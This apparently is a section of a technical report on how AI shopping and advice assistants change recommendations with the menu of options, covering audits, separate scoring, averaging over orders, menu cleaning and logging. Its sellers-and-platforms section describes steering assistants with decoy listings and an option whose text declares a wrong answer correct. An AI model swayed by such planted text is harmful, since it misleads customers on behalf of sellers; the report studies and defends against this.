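An auditor may also want to know how much damage a hostile seller could do. *Prism-1* (Teng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tried ten irrelevant options on each question and counted a decision as steerable if any of them moved the answer from one original option to another. Jev's decisions were steerable 10.9% of the time, but some of those changes could be noise, since ten tries give the answer ten chances to change. When the question was repeated with no added option, 5.1% of decisions still changed. For Mercury Decide, a competing model, the figures were 16.0% and 1.5%, so the difference between the models is larger once noise is taken into account.

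The assistant's stated confidence is a poor guide to which choices are close. In *Consider, Then Choose*, Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B choose among 20 labels and also score each label separately. Reshuffling the list changed more than a third of the model's answers when the separate scores implied less than 80% confidence in the top label, but only 7% when they implied at least 99.9%. Yet the model's average confidence when it read the whole list barely differed between the least and the most certain questions, at 93% and 99.5%.

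These figures apply only to the model the auditor tested. Allouah and colleagues found that different models gave the same eight products very different market shares, so an operator that changes its model needs a new audit.

### Checking switches against the intended rule

An auditor who counted every switch as a fault would fail an adviser that minimises regret correctly. The auditor has to know which rule the adviser is meant to follow and work out the correct recommendation from each menu under that rule. In the earlier example of the farmer's crops, A pays 6 in either kind of year, B pays 10 in a dry year and 3 in a wet one, and C pays 0 in a dry year and 12 in a wet one.

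| Menu | Minimax regret over the menu | Minimax regret over a fixed set of A, B and C | Expected payoff, 50% chance of a wet year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | B | A | B |
| A, B, C | A | A | B |
| A, B and a crop that pays 5 in both years | B | A | B |
| A, B and a copy of B | B | A | B |

If the farmer has accepted the first rule, the adviser should switch to A when C is added to the menu. An adviser that recommends B from all four menus would pass a test of contraction consistency but fail this one, because it exposes her to a shortfall she asked it to avoid. The adviser should never switch because of the crop that pays 5, since a dominated option can't affect anyone's regret.

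If a language model supplies the payoffs, the auditor should compare its estimates from menu to menu as well as the final recommendations. Suppose the model estimates that B pays 10 in a dry year, but lowers this to 8 when the decoy crop that pays 5 is on the list. The largest regrets are then 2 for A and 3 for B, so the rule picks A. The arithmetic is correct, but adding the decoy changed the model's estimate and therefore the recommendation.

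The operator has to write the rule down before the test, so nobody can invent one afterwards to fit the switches. Without a written rule, the fairest standard is what customers will take the advice to mean, and the operator should have to explain any switch between A and B.

### Scoring each option separately

The most direct remedy is to have the assistant score each option without seeing the others, then recommend the one that scores highest. The rest of the list can't affect an option's score, so adding an option or changing the order can't reverse the ranking of two existing options.

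Rajput and colleagues tried this by asking Jev a separate yes/no question about each label. The dependence on the list vanished, with typical shifts of no more than 0.02 nats. But the highest-scoring label was correct 8.7 percentage points less often than Jev's choice from the list. With 128 labels, accuracy was 69% instead of 85%. Ties between scores explain little of the gap.

Other experiments suggest that the accuracy lost by scoring options separately depends mostly on training. Teng and colleagues trained two open models to read each option in its own block of text, without seeing the other options, and trained the same models on the same data to choose from a list. Gemma 4 12B got 79.5% right with separate scoring and 80.4% with the list, while Qwen3-8B got 78.0% and 77.9%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Without training, separate scoring was about 3 to 6 points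 behind. Even after training, it was about 4 points behind on a benchmark that the training data didn't cover.

*Joint or Per-Option?* (Stekel, 2026) found that in much smaller models, separate scoring beat joint reading by 5.8 points on a scale that corrects for lucky guesses, and by 2.8 points when both methods used about the same amount of computation in training. The advantage appeared only when the starting model had already learned to judge one candidate at a time. A developer who puts yes/no questions to Jev can therefore expect the 8.7-point loss, but a model trained to answer them may lose much less.

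Separate scoring can also be slower. Stekel's version needed 5 to 13 times as many passes through the model. It at most doubled the median response time but more than quadrupled the average, because requests with many options took much longer. Teng and colleagues avoided the extra passes by processing all the blocks in a single pass, which took slightly less computation than reading the list.

A more basic objection is that separate scoring removes good reasons for menu dependence along with bad ones. An assistant that sees only laptop B can't tell whether B is the most expensive on the quote, so it can't apply the employer's rule. It will also miss what C's listing reveals about B's repair policy. An assistant that sees only one crop can't work out how far that crop falls short of the best one. Du and Liu (2026), in *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models*,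 object that a model which judges job candidates one at a time can't take account of how they compare. Teng and colleagues accept that their method is less suited to questions such as "which is the odd one out?"

A developer can often keep justified menu dependence by moving it out of the model. The model can estimate each crop's payoffs separately, and an ordinary program can then calculate the regrets. When C appears, the program switches from B to A as the rule requires, but a dominated crop can no longer alter the estimates. A program can also apply the employer's rule by comparing prices. If facts from one listing bear on another, as with the repair policy, the developer can put them in background information that the model reads before it scores anything. Menu dependence then remains only in rules that an auditor can read. This approach doesn't help when nobody can state the relevant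 comparison in advance, as may happen when a manager wants someone who complements the rest of a shortlist.

### Averaging over orders

A developer who wants the model to compare the options can ask it about the same list in several orders and average the answers. Three laptops have six possible orders, but ten have more than 3.6 million, so developers often use just the rotations, which put every option in every position once. The rotations of A, B, C are ABC, BCA and CAB. If the list starts as C, B, A, the rotations are the other three orders, CBA, BAC and ACB, so the average can still depend on the original order.

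Teng and colleagues trained each model on the same data, then compared the main methods on the same five sets of questions. A decision again counts as steerable if at least one of ten irrelevant options could move it from one original option to another.

| Model and method | Accuracy | Answers changed by one reshuffle | Steerable decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, one order | 80.4% | 7.1% | 11.7% |
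| Gemma, average over rotations | 81.0% | 2.3% | 4.0% |
| Gemma, alphabetical order | 81.1% | 0% | 7.6% |
| Gemma, separate scoring | 79.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen, one order | 77.9% | 7.4% | 11.6% |
| Qwen, average over rotations | 77.9% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen, alphabetical order | 78.7% | 0% | 6.2% |
| Qwen, separate scoring | 78.0% | 0% | 0% |

Averaging reduces both problems but removes neither. If the program sorts the list alphabetically, reshuffling it first won't reveal any effect of order, because the program puts it back in the same order. But sorting from Z to A instead changes 7.2% of Gemma's answers and 8.5% of Qwen's. A merchant could also gain a better position by renaming a product.

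The main benefit of averaging is stability. When Khan and colleagues averaged Laya's answers over up to ten orders, accuracy rose by at most 2.2 points, and none of the gains was clearly different from zero. Averaging over ten orders takes ten times as much computation as using one. But accuracy in a single order overstates how well a model performs, since some of its right answers depend on that order. When Teng and colleagues counted only the questions that the list-reading models got right in every rotation, accuracy fell from 80.4% to 74.9% for Gemma and from 77.9% to 69.6% for Qwen.

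Huang and colleagues combine separate scoring with averaging in a method they call Runoff. The model scores each option alone and keeps the few that together hold 99% of the probability, with a minimum of three. It then compares these in every rotation of its own ranking, so the order of the original list has no effect. Reshuffling the options changed none of the answers of two open models. With 20 options, Runoff was about as accurate as averaging over all the rotations and about three to four times faster, but it scored a few points lower on questions that needed reasoning. Average accuracy was 69.0% with the full method and 63.3% with the separate scores alone.

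Runoff doesn't reliably eliminate decoys. It always keeps at least three options, so on a menu of A, B and C, the decoy C remains in the final comparison. On a longer menu, a decoy that is only slightly worse than B will often score well enough to reach that comparison. Huang and colleagues tested the effect of changing the order of options, but not of adding options.

Using a larger model or more reasoning is a less dependable remedy. According to *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, neither consistently reduces the influence of how a prompt describes a purchase, and step-by-step reasoning significantly increased it in two Qwen models. Reasoning sometimes helped in *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, where models played a game of choosing among baskets of hidden prizes. But Dolan (2026) reports in *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* that the researchers estimated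 reasoning agents could cost 30 to 100 times as much to run as standard ones.

### Cleaning the menu and admitting a tie

A program can remove dominated options and duplicates before the model sees the list. This takes almost no computation, and the customer loses nothing if the listings mention everything she cares about. Rajput and colleagues recommend removing near-duplicates, and Teng and colleagues recommend merging them even when the model scores each option separately. A copy can't change which original option scores highest, but it takes some of the probability, which could put the winner below a threshold the operator set.

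If C is a dominated laptop that costs more than B, removing it makes B the most expensive on the list, and the employer's rule then forbids B. The program should therefore apply any rule that depends on the full quote before removing any options. It also needs a criterion for when two similar options count as duplicates. Removing dominated options can't prevent a compromise effect, because the extreme option that causes it is the best in some respect and so isn't dominated.

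Formulas that rescale scores or measure regret can use a fixed reference set with almost no extra work beyond choosing it and keeping it up to date. How to give a language model a fixed reference set is less clear. A developer could show it the same reference laptops every time and let it recommend only those in stock, but the unavailable ones might then act as phantom decoys. For probabilities, Rajput and colleagues advise comparing them only when they come from the same list and resetting any thresholds when the list changes.

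When the choice remains unstable, the assistant can say so. It might compare A and B in both orders, with and without C, and recommend one only if it wins every time. This takes at least four calls, and more if the assistant's answers are noisy. If neither option wins every time, the assistant could tell the customer that it can't reliably choose between them, but that A is faster and B lasts longer. Saying they are equally good would claim too much, because models also give unstable answers about options that people rate very differently. Testing this way also makes the advice less decisive, since order alone decided 14% of the trade-offs in the asset experiment.

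A seller could abuse this remedy too. If the assistant would normally recommend A, B's seller might add a decoy that makes the choice unstable, so that the assistant reports a tie instead. Removing dominated options first would block the simplest version of this tactic. If the adviser follows a rule that requires a switch, as the farmer's adviser might, it should explain the rule instead of reporting a tie.

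### Sellers and platforms

A seller can add a listing to the menu, and a platform can decide which listings appear and in what order. Either can therefore influence a menu-dependent assistant's recommendation without changing A or B.

Teng and colleagues measured an especially crude version of this. To each question they added an option whose text named one of the wrong answers as correct. Depending on the method, models shown the whole list switched to the named answer on 3 to 55% of questions. Scoring each option separately prevented the effect. A merchant could try the same thing by adding a cheap laptop whose description recommends the merchant's expensive one, and it could work even if nobody bought the cheap laptop.

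Sellers can also rewrite their existing listings. This suggests how much an assistant's choice can be worth to them, though it isn't menu dependence. When a description said that over 10,000 customers had chosen a product, GPT-4o preferred it to an equivalent product until it cost about 13% more. Buecheler and colleagues also estimated the value of first place on the list, a position the platform controls. It was worth at most 3.2% of the price for models that responded strongly to prices, 14% for GPT-4o mini, and more than 80% for two models that largely ignored prices.

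All of this can happen without a seller intending to manipulate anyone. *Toolflation* (2026) studies a market in which AI agents write the descriptions of software tools that other agents buy. The sellers' agents received neutral instructions but still optimised their descriptions for AI buyers, which distorted the market.

A platform's default can also affect what a model chooses. Dolan reports that in the game with hidden prizes, people accepted a preselected basket about 88% of the time and several models accepted it 99 to 100% of the time. But models don't always follow a platform's preferences. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) compared the Amazon sellers that models chose with Amazon's default sellers. The two often differed, because the models gave more weight to price and ratings, while Amazon's algorithm heavily favoured products that Amazon sold or shipped. Specific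 instructions moved the models' choices closer to what a user needed.

Simulations go further than these measurements, but their results depend on their designers' assumptions. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulated a platform and six sellers that learn by trial and error what makes an AI shopper buy. The shopper was a formula that added bonuses for position, badges, sales language and a nearby decoy. When the platform and sellers both learned to exploit the formula, consumers' value for money fell by 37%. It fell by 29% with only the position bonus switched on, and hardly changed with only the decoy bonus.

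This isn't evidence that decoys are harmless or that they work. Affonso built a decoy effect into the formula and based its size partly on studies of people. The position bonus came from measurements of real shopping agents, but it was much larger than the differences in quality and price. Position therefore unsurprisingly dominated the results. The simulation is more useful for showing how the effects could combine. When only the sellers learned and the platform kept ranking products by quality, consumers ended up almost 10% better off than in a market without sales language, because the better sellers could afford more of it.

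When an assistant gives a customer a shortlist, it controls the menu. In *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026) model an assistant that always shows each customer the two products that are truly best for her. Customers in the model give too much weight to whichever of price and quality stands out. A customer who would choose the best product over a poor one may choose a middling product over the best one when the assistant shows her those two, because the price difference now stands out. She can end up worse off even though the best product is still on her list and has become cheaper. This result depends on the model's assumption about how people compare products, but it gives auditors a reason to check what customers buy as well as how the assistant ranks products.

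### What to log

An auditor can't reconstruct any of this from a record that says only "recommended B". For each call, the log should contain:

- every option the model received, in order, with its full text and price at the time
- the options that the system found but removed, and why it removed them
- the customer's request, the instructions to the model, the model's version and its settings
- the rule and reference set in use, with the date of each
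- the model's estimates, probabilities and answer, and which options the customer saw
- who supplied each listing, and whether anyone paid for its place

Rajput and colleagues kept one record per call and had their program stop if Jev reported a different version. Buecheler and colleagues published their prompts, their code, and the log of every trial, so others can rerun the audit on new models.

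With such a log, an auditor can investigate a complaint by replaying the customer's call. Suppose the assistant recommended B from the list C, A, B. The auditor can run that list many times, then run it without C, and then run all three options in other orders. If the log left out the order, the auditor couldn't tell whether the assistant chose B because C was on the list or because A wasn't first. Replaying gives the rate at which the assistant recommends B from each list, but it can't show what the assistant would have recommended in the customer's own call if the list had been different. It also requires the same version of the model, so the operator should audit a version before its provider retires it.

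Logs from ordinary use provide weaker evidence than an experiment. If the assistant recommends B more often when C is listed, it may be because the merchant tends to add C in weeks when B is on sale. An operator can rule this out by hiding C from a small, random share of requests and comparing the results. If C is a dominated laptop whose listing mentions everything that matters, the customers who don't see it lose nothing.
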